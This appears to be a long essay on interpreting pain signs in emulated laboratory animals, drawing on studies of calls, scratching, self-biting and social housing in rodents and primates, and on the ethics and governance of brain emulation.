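A scripted bystander would allow a better test of whether calls respond to an audience. In *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, researchers showed wild chimpanzees a model snake, then compared their calls in the 30 seconds before and after another chimpanzee arrived. A laboratory could make the same comparison with an injured emulated chimpanzee by having a scripted one walk in partway through the recording. The injury would be the same before and after, so a sudden change in calling would probably be a response to the newcomer.

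The choice of newcomer would matter because the emulated chimpanzee would remember the donor's group and might not call to a stranger or a low-ranking juvenile. Any calls in the script would also have to make social sense. In *Chimpanzees Extract Social Information from Agonistic Screams*, Slocombe, Kaller and colleagues (2010) played recorded fights to chimpanzees. The listeners looked towards the sound for longer when the calls contradicted the group's dominance order, for example if a high-ranking chimpanzee seemed to be screaming because a low-ranking one was attacking it.

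### Scratching and tension

Monkeys and apes scratch when they itch, but they also scratch in tense situations when nothing seems to be irritating their skin. Biologists call this second kind of scratching a displacement activity. In 1992, Maestripieri and colleagues proposed it as a general sign of a bad emotional state.

Much of the evidence concerns social situations. According to the introduction to *Self-directed behavior reflects social stress in captive Asian elephants*, primates show more self-directed behaviour after fights, and researchers have linked the behaviour to dominance rank and to uncertainty about being attacked. *Evaluating Self-Directed Behaviours and Their Association with Emotional Arousal* adds that it becomes less frequent after friendly contact or reconciliation.

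Drug experiments make the link with anxiety more convincing. *Behavioural Profiles in Captive-Bred Cynomolgus Macaques* reports that monkeys scratch and yawn less after lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, and more after FG 7142, which causes anxiety. Larger doses have larger effects. *Pacing behaviour in laboratory macaques is an unreliable indicator of acute stress* relies on drug experiments that Schino and colleagues published in 1996 and combines scratching, self-grooming and body shaking into a single measure of stress.

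Lorazepam isn't a painkiller. If it reduces a monkey's scratching, the monkey was probably anxious, but that doesn't show whether pain caused the anxiety. In Descovich's study, which is more relevant to pain, scratching did not clearly change after either surgery or painkillers.

Even as a sign of distress, scratching doesn't always match predictions. In *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias*, researchers gave marmosets good or bad experiences while other marmosets watched. They expected more scratching after the bad experiences. Instead, the observers scratched more after watching the good experience, and the marmosets that had the bad experience scratched less afterwards.

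Primates can also scratch for non-social reasons. Chimpanzees and mandrills do it more after giving wrong answers in cognitive tests, and one study found more self-directed behaviour in orangutans when they had to wait longer between trials. An emulated chimpanzee might therefore scratch because its simulated food was late.

Pain researchers and stress researchers sometimes count the same actions as evidence for different things. Paterson and colleagues counted self-grooming, which they defined to include scratching, as behaviour associated with pain. They also listed body shaking as a sign of pain. Both belong to the stress measure based on Schino's work. Chewing without food is one of Descovich's three candidates for a sign of pain, but *Behavioural Profiles* lists it as a displacement activity. Body shaking in Descovich's monkeys increased after surgery from less than once to about three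 times in 20 minutes, and the painkiller didn't clearly reduce it. This fits anxiety or general illness at least as well as pain.

Scratching is even harder to interpret when another monkey is present. *Why help others?* describes experiments in which Japanese macaques scratched after watching another macaque scratch, and Barbary macaques groomed themselves more when a companion was stressed. The watching monkeys may have become distressed themselves, or only copied the other's behaviour. If two emulated macaques share a cage and one is injured, scratching by the other could likewise be a sign of distress or just imitation.

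A scripted companion that scratched could therefore make a comfortable emulated monkey look tense. *Affective bodily responses in monkeys predict subsequent pessimism, but not vice versa* describes an experiment in which six Japanese macaques watched videos of a scratching monkey and, as controls, a resting monkey and a landscape. Showing an emulated monkey the same three scenes would help to separate the effect of seeing a scratch from the effects of another monkey's company and of movement on a screen.

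### Monkeys that bite themselves

Some captive rhesus monkeys bite their own hands, arms and legs. *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory* (2026) gives estimates that 5 to 25 per cent of macaques at American primate centres do this. The range is wide partly because researchers define the problem differently. When Novak and colleagues surveyed 362 macaques at one centre, 25 per cent bit themselves, but only 11 per cent had a wound that a veterinarian could find.

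Wounds are a poor guide to how often a monkey bites itself. According to *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury*, self-injuring monkeys at one centre bit themselves every day but had only about two serious wounds in five years. Most bites left small cuts or scrapes at worst.

Living alone is an important risk factor for self-injury. *Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour* lists the age at which a macaque was first caged alone and the share of its first four years spent that way. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* adds being raised in a nursery instead of by the mother.

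Colony records can't prove that isolation causes self-biting, since staff may have moved some monkeys to single cages because they were already difficult. But *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* reports that monkeys deliberately raised in isolation scratched and grasped themselves more than others did. Self-biting has also become less common at primate centres since they changed how they manage their colonies. The link is therefore probably causal, at least in part.

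A monkey may bite itself because biting brings relief. For *A Study of Spontaneous Self-Injurious Behavior and Neuroimaging in Rhesus Macaques* (2025), researchers filmed ten self-injuring macaques. Five bit their hands and five their legs, in clusters of bites lasting about a second and a half each. The monkeys were mostly quiet beforehand, and afterwards they were either quiet again or made repetitive movements. The researchers think the biting may have relieved the monkeys or given them some stimulation in a dull environment. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms* says that biting returns a monkey's heart rate to normal, which also suggests that biting calms the monkey.

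This doesn't make self-biting a sign that a monkey was already in pain. A monkey could be distressed but uninjured, bite its arm to calm down, and only then feel pain, from the bite itself.

Studies of self-injury can also prolong its likely cause, single housing. In *Neurocognitive dysfunction and pharmacological intervention using guanfacine in a rhesus macaque model*, researchers housed 19 self-injuring males alone, partly to be sure that the monkeys had inflicted their own wounds.

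### A macaque emulated alone

An emulated macaque could scratch itself with no other animal present if its simulated body had working hands and skin that sent sensory signals to the brain. The computer could log the exact time and place of every scratch, which is far easier than coding hours of video.

Working out why the macaque scratched would be much harder. Running it alone would remove the dominant neighbours and recent fights that usually make macaques scratch, but isolation can itself make monkeys scratch and bite themselves. The emulated macaque could therefore scratch more or less without any change in pain. If the donor had spent its first years alone in a cage, its emulation might bite itself even with compatible companions, so a donor that grew up with its mother and other young macaques would be a safer choice.

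The macaque's scratching is more likely to be related to an injured hand if it scratched around that hand than if it scratched all over its body. The laboratory could also check whether the skin's itch-sensing neurons had fired just beforehand. If they hadn't, ordinary itching would be a less likely explanation.

Drugs that act on the brain would not show conclusively why the macaque was scratching. If simulated lorazepam stopped the scratching, the macaque might have been anxious about being alone or because its hand hurt. A simulated opioid could also reduce scratching by making the macaque drowsy. A better test would be to block the signals from the injured hand, as lidocaine did in Yu's rats, without acting on the brain. If the macaque then scratched less, the injury had been causing some of the scratching, through pain, itch or worry about the hand.

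## What does living alone do to pain and to its signs?

Mice that recover alone from surgery or nerve damage are probably in somewhat more pain than mice that recover with a companion, though some experiments found little difference. There is much less evidence that lone mice hide their pain. None of the researchers below discuss emulation, so the conclusions about emulated animals are extrapolated from living ones.

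Company can change both how much pain an animal is in and how much of it shows. Suppose an injured mouse writhes half as much when a cage mate joins it. The mouse may be in as much pain as before but writhe less, or the cage mate may have eased the pain, which would be social buffering. Company may ease fear in a similar way, as the faster return of 50-kHz calls in trios of rats suggests. To tell whether the mouse is in less pain or only writhing less, researchers need a measure that has little to do with communication, such as how much painkiller the mouse chooses to drink. Writhing, grimacing and calling are less suitable because other mice can see or hear them.

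### Pain itself

Pham, Hagman and colleagues (2010), in *Housing environment influences the need for pain relief during post-operative recovery*, let mice dose themselves with a painkiller after either surgery on the caecum, part of the gut, or anaesthesia alone. For two weeks, one of each mouse's water bottles contained the drug. Mice that had surgery drank more of it than mice that had only the anaesthetic, as expected if drinking reflects pain. Mice housed with company drank less of it than mice housed alone.

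This is the best evidence that company changes the pain itself, because a mouse at a water bottle isn't signalling to anyone. It isn't conclusive, since a lone mouse might drink more out of boredom, or because the drug relieves some other discomfort of living alone. If either explanation is right, lone mice should drink more even without surgery.

Experiments on nerve damage support the same conclusion. In 2010, Norman and co-workers studied mice with an injured nerve. According to NEJM, those that lived alone were more sensitive to touch and behaved in a more depressed way than those that did not. They also had more of an inflammatory molecule in the frontal cortex. Ohio State University's *Companionship has the potential to reduce pain caused by nerve damage* reports that, among nerve-injured mice that researchers had also stressed, those living alone had more inflammation and were more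 sensitive to touch than those with a partner.

Stress hormones might explain the difference. *Beyond the Knife* describes another experiment by Norman's team, in which repeatedly restraining mice before the nerve injury made them more sensitive afterwards. A drug that stops the body making these hormones prevented the increase. But living alone doesn't always raise stress hormones. In *Effects of separated pair housing of female C57BL/6JRj mice on well-being* (Hohlbaum, Merle and colleagues, 2022), healthy females living alone had about the same levels as females in groups, both after a day and after eight weeks. Isolation may matter more when an animal is already injured or stressed.

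A lone animal may also hurt more because its injury is worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Shacking up is good for you (if you're a mouse)* (2009) describes an experiment in which Karelina and colleagues induced strokes in 20 male mice. All ten that lived with a female survived the week, compared with four of the ten that lived alone. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred such experiments. The isolated mice also had four times as much brain damage. Nobody measured pain, but if company limits damage, it could reduce pain without directly affecting how the brain handles it.

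### Alone, together or behind a grid

*Impact of 'living apart together' on postoperative recovery of mice* (Van Loo, Kuin and Sommer, 2007) compared 28 female mice in three kinds of housing. Ten lived alone, nine shared a cage with another female, and nine had a neighbour behind a grid. The researchers implanted transmitters in the mice's abdomens to record heart rate, temperature and activity, and followed the animals for three weeks after surgery.

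*Evaluation of Cage Mate–induced Postsurgical Trauma in Mice* (Tirado-Muñiz, Spangler and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of surgery on mice living alone and mice living with a cage mate that had not had surgery. Judging by heart rate and behaviour, surgery affected the lone mice more. They also groomed themselves more, which could be a sign of tension, or could be because they had no cage mate to groom them.

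The mice behind the grid did no better than those living alone. Their heart rates were higher than was normal for either of the other groups, and Van Loo and colleagues concluded that the grid may have been the most stressful housing. They recommend keeping a mouse alone if it can't have full contact with a companion.

This may be because the grid made each mouse a mild but permanent threat to its neighbour. The two could always see and smell each other, but they couldn't huddle, groom each other, fight or get away. Lack of touch can't explain the result, because the lone mice had nobody to touch either. According to the review *Pain*, mild social threat seems to make mice more sensitive to pain, whereas strong threat makes them less sensitive. This would explain why Langford's male mice showed more pain behaviour when a barrier separated them from a healthy stranger, and less when the two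 could touch freely. However, Langford's effect depended on testosterone, so it may not apply to Van Loo's mice, which were female.

Hohlbaum's results suggest that the stress of living behind a partition can fade. Her team put 16 healthy female mice in cages divided by a clear, perforated wall, each next to an unfamiliar female. After the first night, their droppings contained about 97 units of stress-hormone products, compared with 54 for lone mice and 61 for mice in groups. Eight weeks later, the difference had gone. The divided pairs also built better nests than lone mice at both times (4.1 against 2.6 in week eight, on a scale from 0 to 5). But the divided cages had stronger ventilation, which could have caused some of the early stress or led the mice to build thicker nests.

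Swiss authorities currently rank the options in the opposite order to Van Loo. They class full isolation of male mice as severity degree 3, and contact by sight, sound and smell as degree 1. Swiss 3RCC's *Alone or Together?* describes a project to test whether this ranking is right, and whether it matters if the neighbour is familiar, dominant or female.

### Experiments that found little difference

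In 2012, Jirkof and co-workers opened the abdomens of female mice that lived alone or in pairs, and gave painkillers to some of them. Signs of pain, such as pressing the belly down, increased after surgery, and housing made little difference. The clearest effect was that, without painkillers, lone mice burrowed less after surgery than paired ones.

The pairs may have gained little from each other because they hardly interacted just after treatment, when social contact fell from its usual 64 per cent of their behaviour to less than 1 per cent. An observer could see a paired mouse withdraw from its companion, but a lone mouse in the same pain can't show this sign, even if it hides nothing, because it has no companion.

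Tirado-Muñiz and colleagues found no difference in grimacing between females housed alone and those housed in pairs, but their experiment was very unlikely to detect one. They cut only through the skin of the back and gave every mouse that had this surgery a long-acting opioid. Grimace scores stayed close to zero in all groups, so there was little pain that company could have relieved or isolation could have hidden.

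The paired mice built better nests after surgery, but two mice had worked on each nest. Before surgery, the pairs that would stay together always worked an added piece of cotton into their nest within ten minutes, while mice living alone did so only about 60 per cent of the time. Pairs with one healthy mouse also lost less weight than the other groups. The team suggests this could be due to the healthy companion, but the average for those pairs included the healthy mice, which had not had surgery.

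### Which companion helps?

Some of the conflict in the evidence comes from treating all company as the same. The table compares shorter experiments in which researchers watched how a mouse in pain behaved beside different companions.

| Injured mouse | Companion | Pain behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Either sex, acid in abdomen | Cage mate, also injected | More than alone |
| Either sex, acid in abdomen | Stranger, also injected | About the same as alone |
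| Male | Healthy male stranger, free contact | Less |
| Male | Healthy male stranger behind a barrier | More |
| Mouse confined in a "jail" | Free female that stays close | Apparently less |

The last row comes from *Social approach to pain in laboratory mice* (Langford, Tuttle and colleagues, 2009), the most direct test of social buffering here. Females spent more time near a cage mate that was in pain, and the mouse in pain seemed to suffer less when a female stayed close. The females approached because the mouse was in pain, so a preference for sitting beside calmer mice is an unlikely explanation for the second result. Females without the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, also approached.

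Males are less consistent. Scientific American's *Mice Will Approach Another Mouse in Pain* reports that males in that experiment did not approach a familiar male in pain, and that in later work the response depended on rank. Company can still help males. Karelina's paired males all survived their strokes, though they lived with females, who were neither rivals nor strangers. In *Experimental and husbandry procedures as potential modifiers of the results*, researchers returned mice to their former cage mates three days after surgery. Males took about two hours to settle, compared with one hour for females, and some males fought briefly. The mice soon began to regain weight, but they might have done so alone, since the researchers describe no comparison group.

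A companion that is also in pain could comfort a mouse, or it could make the mouse's pain worse, since pain sensitivity can spread between cage mates. In the Tirado-Muñiz experiment, mice built equally good nests whether or not their companion had had surgery, but the mice were probably in too little pain for this to be a good test.

### When does it pay to show pain?

Evolutionary biologists have a general argument about when an animal should show pain. A visible sign costs energy, and a predator or rival may notice it and attack. Companions may also notice it and help. In a simplified form of the argument, natural selection should favour a signal of pain if

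chance of help × value of help > energy spent + chance that an enemy notices × harm done

A lone animal is very unlikely to get help, so it should signal pain less than an animal with familiar companions. An animal near a rival or predator should signal least. This applies to signals, not to cues such as a limp.

Visible injury can be dangerous, at least for squid. *Pain* describes an experiment in which researchers removed part of one arm from some squid and then exposed them to predatory fish. The fish preferred to attack the injured squid. But squid injured without anaesthetic, whose nerves had become more sensitive, defended themselves earlier than squid injured under anaesthetic, and this improved their survival. The sensitivity made the squid more watchful, so pain can be useful even to an animal that no others will help.

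The benefits of signalling pain are harder to find. According to the same review, observers have only rarely and anecdotally recorded animals other than parents helping a wounded member of their species. It mentions ants that tend the wounds of nestmates, and zebrafish that stay near an injured fish and reduce its distress. In mice, the main benefit may be the comfort of a companion that comes closer. That would be enough to favour a signal that took little effort and carried little risk, and a grimace is easy to make and visible only at close range.

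The mouse experiments support the argument only in part. Injured mice writhed more beside a cage mate than beside a stranger, as the argument predicts. But those cage mates were writhing too, so they couldn't offer much help. Males showed less pain beside a strange male they could touch, which looks like concealment from a rival, but stress could equally have dulled their pain. Jirkof's lone mice showed about as many signs of pain as her paired ones, although they had nobody to signal to.

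An animal can also look normal without concealing anything. In *Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors*, mice with nerve injuries stayed abnormally sensitive to touch for weeks. They still ran as far on a wheel as uninjured mice, and in the second week after surgery they were just as sociable with a stranger. Their injury may not have hurt much until something touched it, or running may have mattered more to them than the pain.

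### A lone emulation

An emulated mouse run alone might be distressed before anyone simulates an injury, though the evidence is mixed. Spani, Arras and Koenig (2003), in *Higher heart rate of laboratory mice housed individually vs in pairs*, suggest that the raised heart rates of mice housed alone may reflect a lasting loss of welfare. In *Resocialization mitigates depressive behaviors induced by social isolation stress in mice*, isolated mice spent more time floating motionless in a swimming test, and returning them to company reversed this. Self-biting in isolated monkeys is a more extreme example. However, *Effects of single housing on behavior, corticosterone level and body weight* found that four weeks alone did not change anxiety or responses to stress in mice of either sex, though it made them avoid other mice.

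The donor's housing may matter more than the emulation's. An emulation that runs for an hour has no time to develop effects of isolation that take weeks to appear, but it would inherit them from a donor that had lived alone. Donors may well have lived alone, because laboratories often separate animals after implanting recording devices. In *Assessment of post-laparotomy pain in laboratory mice by telemetric recording*, researchers kept each male alone for two weeks after surgery because they suspected that its female companion would disturb healing and interfere with measurements of its nest.

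There is better evidence that the emulation's pain could be greater when it was alone, since Pham's mice and the nerve-injured mice both did worse without company. How much of this effect the emulation would show depends on its simulated body. If isolation worsens pain through inflammation, an emulation without an immune system would not have that part of the effect. Even if a programmer fixed the strength of the signals from the injured paw, company could still change how the nervous system processed them. *Pain* notes that the brain can strengthen or weaken these signals as early as the spinal cord.

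A laboratory could run the same injured emulated animal with and without a companion to investigate whether company eases pain or only changes how the animal shows it. If company reduced firing in the pain pathways of the spinal cord, it would probably be easing the pain. If the firing stayed the same, the result would be less clear, because company might still ease pain by acting in the brain.

An emulation living alone would certainly show fewer signs of pain, because it can't huddle with a companion or withdraw from one, and there is no bystander to become more sensitive to pain. It might also grimace or writhe less, but this is conjecture, and Jirkof's results count against it.

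A scripted companion could make things worse if it had an image, a voice and a smell but no body to touch, because it would resemble the neighbour behind Van Loo's grid. Nobody has tested this, but the grid results are a reason either to give the companion a solid, warm body before using it to comfort an emulated animal or to leave the animal alone.

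## What can be inferred from a call, a silence or a bystander's change?

A single call or silence is usually weak evidence about whether an emulated animal is in pain. A bystander becoming more sensitive can be stronger evidence, if the change was caused by the injured animal's nervous system and not just by a smell that a programmer attached to the wound. Neither kind of evidence settles whether the emulation feels anything, which philosophers dispute even for a very accurate copy.

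### Signs in each kind of housing

The table extrapolates from living animals to emulated ones. It assumes an accurate emulation whose simulated body can move and call.

| Sign | Alone | With a scripted companion | With a co-emulated companion | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic calls when undisturbed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, because pain may raise or lower the rate |
| Squeaks or calls when pinched | Yes | Yes | Yes | Heightened sensitivity, if an uninjured copy calls less |
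| Long 22-kHz calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anxiety more than pain |
| Extra calls for an audience | No | Probably, if the companion seems awake | Yes | That a listener affects calling |
| Grimace or hunched posture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pain, illness or drowsiness |
| Scratching or self-biting | Yes | Yes, perhaps by imitation | Yes, perhaps by imitation | Tension, itch or the effects of isolation |
| Huddling with a companion | No | Only if the companion has a solid body | Yes | A wish for contact |
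| Uninjured animal becomes sensitive to touch | No | Yes, if the script plays the injured animal | Yes | That it detected signs of injury or pain |
| Uninjured animal's pupils widen | No | Yes, if the script plays the injured animal | Yes | Arousal |

Whether a companion seems to affect an emulated animal depends on what researchers measure. When Caldarelli and colleagues gave a live mouse tail shocks, the pupils of the mouse watching it widened, but the watching mouse did not move any differently. In *Contagious itch can be induced in humans but not in rodents*, researchers showed mice a video of another mouse licking and biting a paw injected with formalin. The 12 mice that watched it showed no more pain behaviour than 12 that watched a mouse behaving normally. The paper concludes that video can't transmit pain between rodents, but that seems too broad, since a mouse could be upset or more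 sensitive to touch without licking its own paw.

Bystanders can also change in ways unrelated to their own sensitivity. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* describes an early experiment in which rats trained to press a lever for food pressed it less hard when they saw another rat get foot shocks. If an emulated rat did the same, it might be alarmed or merely distracted.

### An example with invented numbers

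Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an emulated rat is in pain. Suppose also that rats like it call in 30 per cent of sessions when they are in pain and in 20 per cent when they aren't. All of these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of pain after a call:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.25 = 60%

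The rats stay silent in 70 per cent of painful sessions and 80 per cent of painless ones, so the chance of pain after a silence is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.35 / 0.75 = 47%

Silence changes the estimate less than a call does because these rats are usually silent anyway.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the emulation can't call, perhaps because the scan missed a few neurons in the hindbrain. The observer should expect silence in 85 per cent of painful sessions and 90 per cent of painless ones, so a silence lowers the chance of pain only to 49 per cent. A call still raises it to 60 per cent, because a mute emulation could not have made one.

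It matters even more whether pain makes rats call more or less. Yu and colleagues found that injured rats left alone called less than healthy ones. *The Edible Brown Seaweed Ecklonia cava Reduces Hypersensitivity* treats calls of 22 to 27 kHz as a sign of pain after a cut to the paw, and reports that gabapentin reduced them. It compared injured rats with and without the drug, so it doesn't show that the injury had increased calling. If pain suppresses calling and we swap the two rates, a call lowers the chance of pain to 40 per cent and a silence raises it to 53 per cent.

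| Assumption | Chance of pain after a call | After a silence |
|---|---|---|
| Pain increases calling | 60% | 47% |
| Pain increases calling, but the emulation may be mute | 60% | 49% |
| Pain suppresses calling | 40% | 53% |
| Even chance that pain increases or suppresses calling | 50% | 50% |

In the last row the observer learns nothing from listening to one session, however good the microphone.

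More sessions help only if the emulation can call. If it certainly can, and each session is independent, ten silent sessions in a row lower the chance of pain from 50 to 21 per cent. If there is an even chance that it is mute, the same ten silences lower the chance of pain only to 48 per cent. They are mainly evidence of muteness, the chance of which rises from 50 to 94 per cent. Assuming independence is also generous, because ten runs from the same saved state, with the same random activity in the neurons, count as only one run.

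The same arithmetic works for a bystander. Suppose 70 per cent of bystanders become sensitive to touch beside an animal in pain, roughly as Han's mice did, and 10 per cent do so beside an animal that isn't in pain (an invented figure). If a bystander changes, the chance that its companion is in pain rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 25 per cent. This is much better evidence than a call, but its strength depends on the 10 per cent figure. If the simulated wound gives off the same smell whether or not the injured animal is in pain, 70 per cent of bystanders will change in either case, and the estimate stays at 50 per cent.

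### Checks on the emulation

Before injuring an emulated rat, a laboratory should check whether it makes ordinary social calls, for example by separating it from its cage mates and listening for 50-kHz contact calls. With a male mouse, the laboratory could present the scent of a female. After one silent session, this check lowers the estimate only from 49 to 47 per cent, but after ten silent sessions it lowers the estimate from 48 to 21 per cent.

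Different midbrain neurons trigger squeaks and ultrasonic calls, so passing this check would not show that the animal can squeak. A programmer could test squeaking without hurting the animal by activating the squeak neurons directly, but that would not test whether injury makes the animal call.

A check should also present the stimulus in the same way as the experiment. Researchers who showed mice videos on iPads tested whether the mice could see the videos by replacing the iPads with mirrors. The mice approached the mirrors and quickly moved away, which suggests they noticed them, but a mouse might react to a mirror and still not recognise a mouse on a screen.

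The best comparison for an emulation is its own donor, because individual rats differ so much. In sample recordings that Presto and colleagues published, a female that was slow to lose her fear called more when pinched than a quick-learning female, although both had undergone only sham surgery. A laboratory that emulated the quieter rat but compared the emulation with the louder one might wrongly conclude that the emulated voice was faulty.

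Nobody can learn how a donor calls in pain unless it has been in pain. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which the philosopher Anders Sandberg made the related point that virtual animals can replace living ones only once the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require experiments on living animals. One way to limit the harm would be to choose donors that need an operation anyway, as Descovich's macaques did.

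A laboratory can compare an emulation's brain activity, as well as its calls, with the real animal's. Sandberg told Ars Technica in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that a mismatch in internal electrical activity would suggest that the simulation wasn't close at all. Comparing brain activity is a stricter test than counting calls, because a badly wired model could call at the right rate by luck.

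Finally, researchers could play the emulation's calls to living rats, along with recordings of the donor and a scrambled version of each call. If the emulated 22-kHz calls slowed the listeners' hearts as much as the donor's did, and the scrambled ones didn't, the calls would contain whatever living rats respond to. A playback test could reveal, for example, that a simulated larynx was the wrong size. But it tests only the sound, so a loudspeaker playing the donor's own recordings would also pass. Wöhr and Schwarting's rats also approached plain tones almost as readily as real calls.

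### Signs copied from recordings

When part of an emulation doesn't work, its programmers may be tempted to train that part on recordings of animals in pain. The signs it then produces are weak evidence of pain because of what the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the "gaming problem", in an essay carried by YFile (2023), a York University news site. The problem arises when a system that isn't sentient uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it is, and this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

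Their clearest example is a robotic patient built at Imperial College London to train doctors. When a doctor presses too hard, the robot makes a pained face by measuring the pressure and looking up an expression modelled on a typical human response. The face is therefore evidence only of how somebody programmed the robot, though the same face on a person would be good evidence of pain.

Any one sign is weak evidence, so researchers studying living animals look for many different ones. Birch (2024) argues in *Testing for Sentience in AI* that this stops working when a system has information about the criteria people use, because the same information can produce all the signs at once. He said in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI* that this isn't a worry with a mouse, because a mouse doesn't know what people find persuasive.

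An emulated mouse wouldn't know either. Andrews and Birch make an exception for neuron-by-neuron emulations, and say that one showing exactly the same signs of pain as the original animal would give people good reason to take its pain seriously. But that reason holds only if the copied neurons produce the signs. An emulated brain with a voice trained on recordings of injured rats is partly a robotic patient. In the invented example, its programmers trained it to call in 30 per cent of sessions with an injury, whether or not it felt anything, so a call would leave the chance of pain at 50 per cent.

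Andrews and Birch wrote about data from people, so applying their argument to recordings of animals extends it. The two cases also differ in degree, because an emulation can be fitted to recordings a little or a lot. If a programmer adjusts one overall setting until an emulated mouse's courtship calls are as loud as its donor's, the mouse's calls can still provide almost as much evidence about pain as before. But if the programmer adjusts hundreds of settings until the mouse squeals like an injured mouse, the squeals provide almost no evidence of pain.

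As with an emulated bystander, the remedy is to keep such recordings out of the model and use them only to test it. A surprising match would then be stronger evidence than an obvious one, such as a squeal when the rat is pinched, which anyone might build in. If an emulated rat also fell quiet when left alone with a sore paw, as Yu's rats did, and returned to normal when the programmers numbed the paw, it would be hard to argue that somebody had built in the pattern by accident.

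Birch also recommends looking beyond behaviour for computational features that a system can't fake. This suits an emulation, since every modelled neuron can be inspected, but it is hard to know what to look for. Andrews and Birch point out that theories of consciousness rest mostly on evidence from people, so they can't separate what consciousness requires from what merely accompanies it in humans. Any practical emulation will leave something out, such as the support cells between neurons or some of the chemicals that neurons release. Nobody can yet be sure whether such an omission would remove the feeling of pain while leaving the calls intact.

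### Does matching behaviour show felt pain?

The invented example compares rats in pain with rats that aren't. A sceptic about emulation instead compares a copy that feels pain with an equally accurate copy that feels nothing. Both copies would call in 30 per cent of painful sessions and affect a bystander in the same way. Since no number of observations could tell them apart, the disagreement has to be about what pain depends on.

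Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on how a system is organised (what causes the state and what the state causes), not on what the system is made of. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, a forum post about the moral status of language models, calls functionalism a "key crux" and argues that anyone who accepts it and thinks experiences matter morally should consider tormenting an emulated person as wrong as tormenting a living one. The same reasoning would apply to an emulated rat if living rats feel pain.

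In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) describes a similar argument by Tyler Bancroft. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so a computer can in principle simulate them to any degree of precision. Bancroft concludes that if consciousness is a product of what brain cells do, we have to consider that such a simulation might be conscious.

Chomanski also reports Eric Mandelbaum's objection that functionalism may be false. Consciousness might arise from the way the brain converts information between electrical and chemical forms, and the particular hardware of neurons might be essential to it. If so, an emulation that treated each neuron as a simple unit could make every call its donor made and feel nothing. A conscious emulation, if one were possible at all, would have to copy much finer detail.

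In the LessWrong discussion *Ethics of brain emulation*, one commenter hopes that people will someday judge agents by what their algorithms do rather than what they run on. Another replies that anyone who insists on visible behaviour would have to stop caring about paralysed people. The first then concedes that one should consider what a paralysed person's brain would do in other circumstances.

The reply seems right, and it applies directly to an emulated rat with no larynx. Discover Magazine reports a similar worry about lab-grown brain tissue, which it describes as having no body with which to express pain. For a functionalist, calls matter because they help show whether an emulation has the same organisation as its donor. If recordings from inside the model show this better, the emulation's silence hardly matters. For someone who agrees with Mandelbaum, even a perfect set of calls would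 leave the main question open.

### Sandberg's principle

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a rule that people can follow without settling this dispute or believing that an emulated rat feels pain. Sandberg's principle of analogy is that an emulation "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica). In a talk described by Gizmodo, he suggested assuming that an emulation could have the same mental processes as its original.

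Under the principle, an emulated rat keeps its protection even if it stays silent. Sandberg gives brain activity unlike the real animal's as an example of countervailing evidence, and a silence that lowers the chance of pain from 50 to 47 per cent is much weaker evidence than that.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on whether the emulation feels anything. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as writing that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a living one's. That may be a good reason not to torment emulations for fun, but it applies less strongly to a researcher who reluctantly pinches the tail to learn about pain.

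The principle may be too permissive. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who opposes building conscious software, compares the first conscious machines to infants engineered to have mental disabilities. He argues that the machines would have all kinds of defects and might suffer from them. An early emulated rat with a faulty model of the amygdala could be worse off than any living rat, so treating it as an ordinary rat might not be enough. Sandberg himself allows that software might experience something worse than suffering.

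If Mandelbaum is right, on the other hand, the principle protects something that can't be hurt. That mistake often does little harm. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, which could work better than real ones because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would have little effect on an experiment on vision, but in an experiment on signs of pain it would remove what the researchers wanted to study.

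One LessWrong commenter complains that Sandberg's draft discusses the suffering of software without defining suffering. Another replies that everyone who has suffered knows what it is, and that science can't yet do better. Researchers also study pain in rats without agreeing on a definition of what a rat feels, so the lack of a definition seems a weak reason to reject the principle.

Treating an emulated rat like a living one is a sensible default. Under it, researchers need a reason for injuring the emulated rat that would be good enough to justify doing the same to a living rat. People already allow researchers to hurt living rats for some purposes, so the default does not rule out injuring emulated ones.

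### Who would enforce it?

Chomanski argues that the main problem is the power people would have over emulations. He starts by defining a being as vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, only the other can provide it, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulated rat fits this definition unusually well because a laboratory decides whether it has a companion, a painkiller or a working voice.

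Chomanski considers licensing the people who create emulations, monitoring them, and punishing those who mistreat their creations, but doubts that any single authority would do this well. Interest groups might take over the licensing, and inspectors can be ignorant or selfish. He finds little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect the subjects of existing research. The United States Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, and it is hard to see why emulated rats would be better protected.

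He prefers competition among protection agencies for emulated people, who could earn money to pay an agency and switch to another if it served them badly. An emulated rat can't sign a contract, so he proposes letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. Laboratories would then have a reason to avoid abuse, and outsiders would have a reason to look for it. He acknowledges that the people who sue would benefit when abuse occurs, and suggests that companies selling liability insurance to laboratories might limit this problem. He has no answer to the possibility that countries would weaken their definitions of abuse to attract research.

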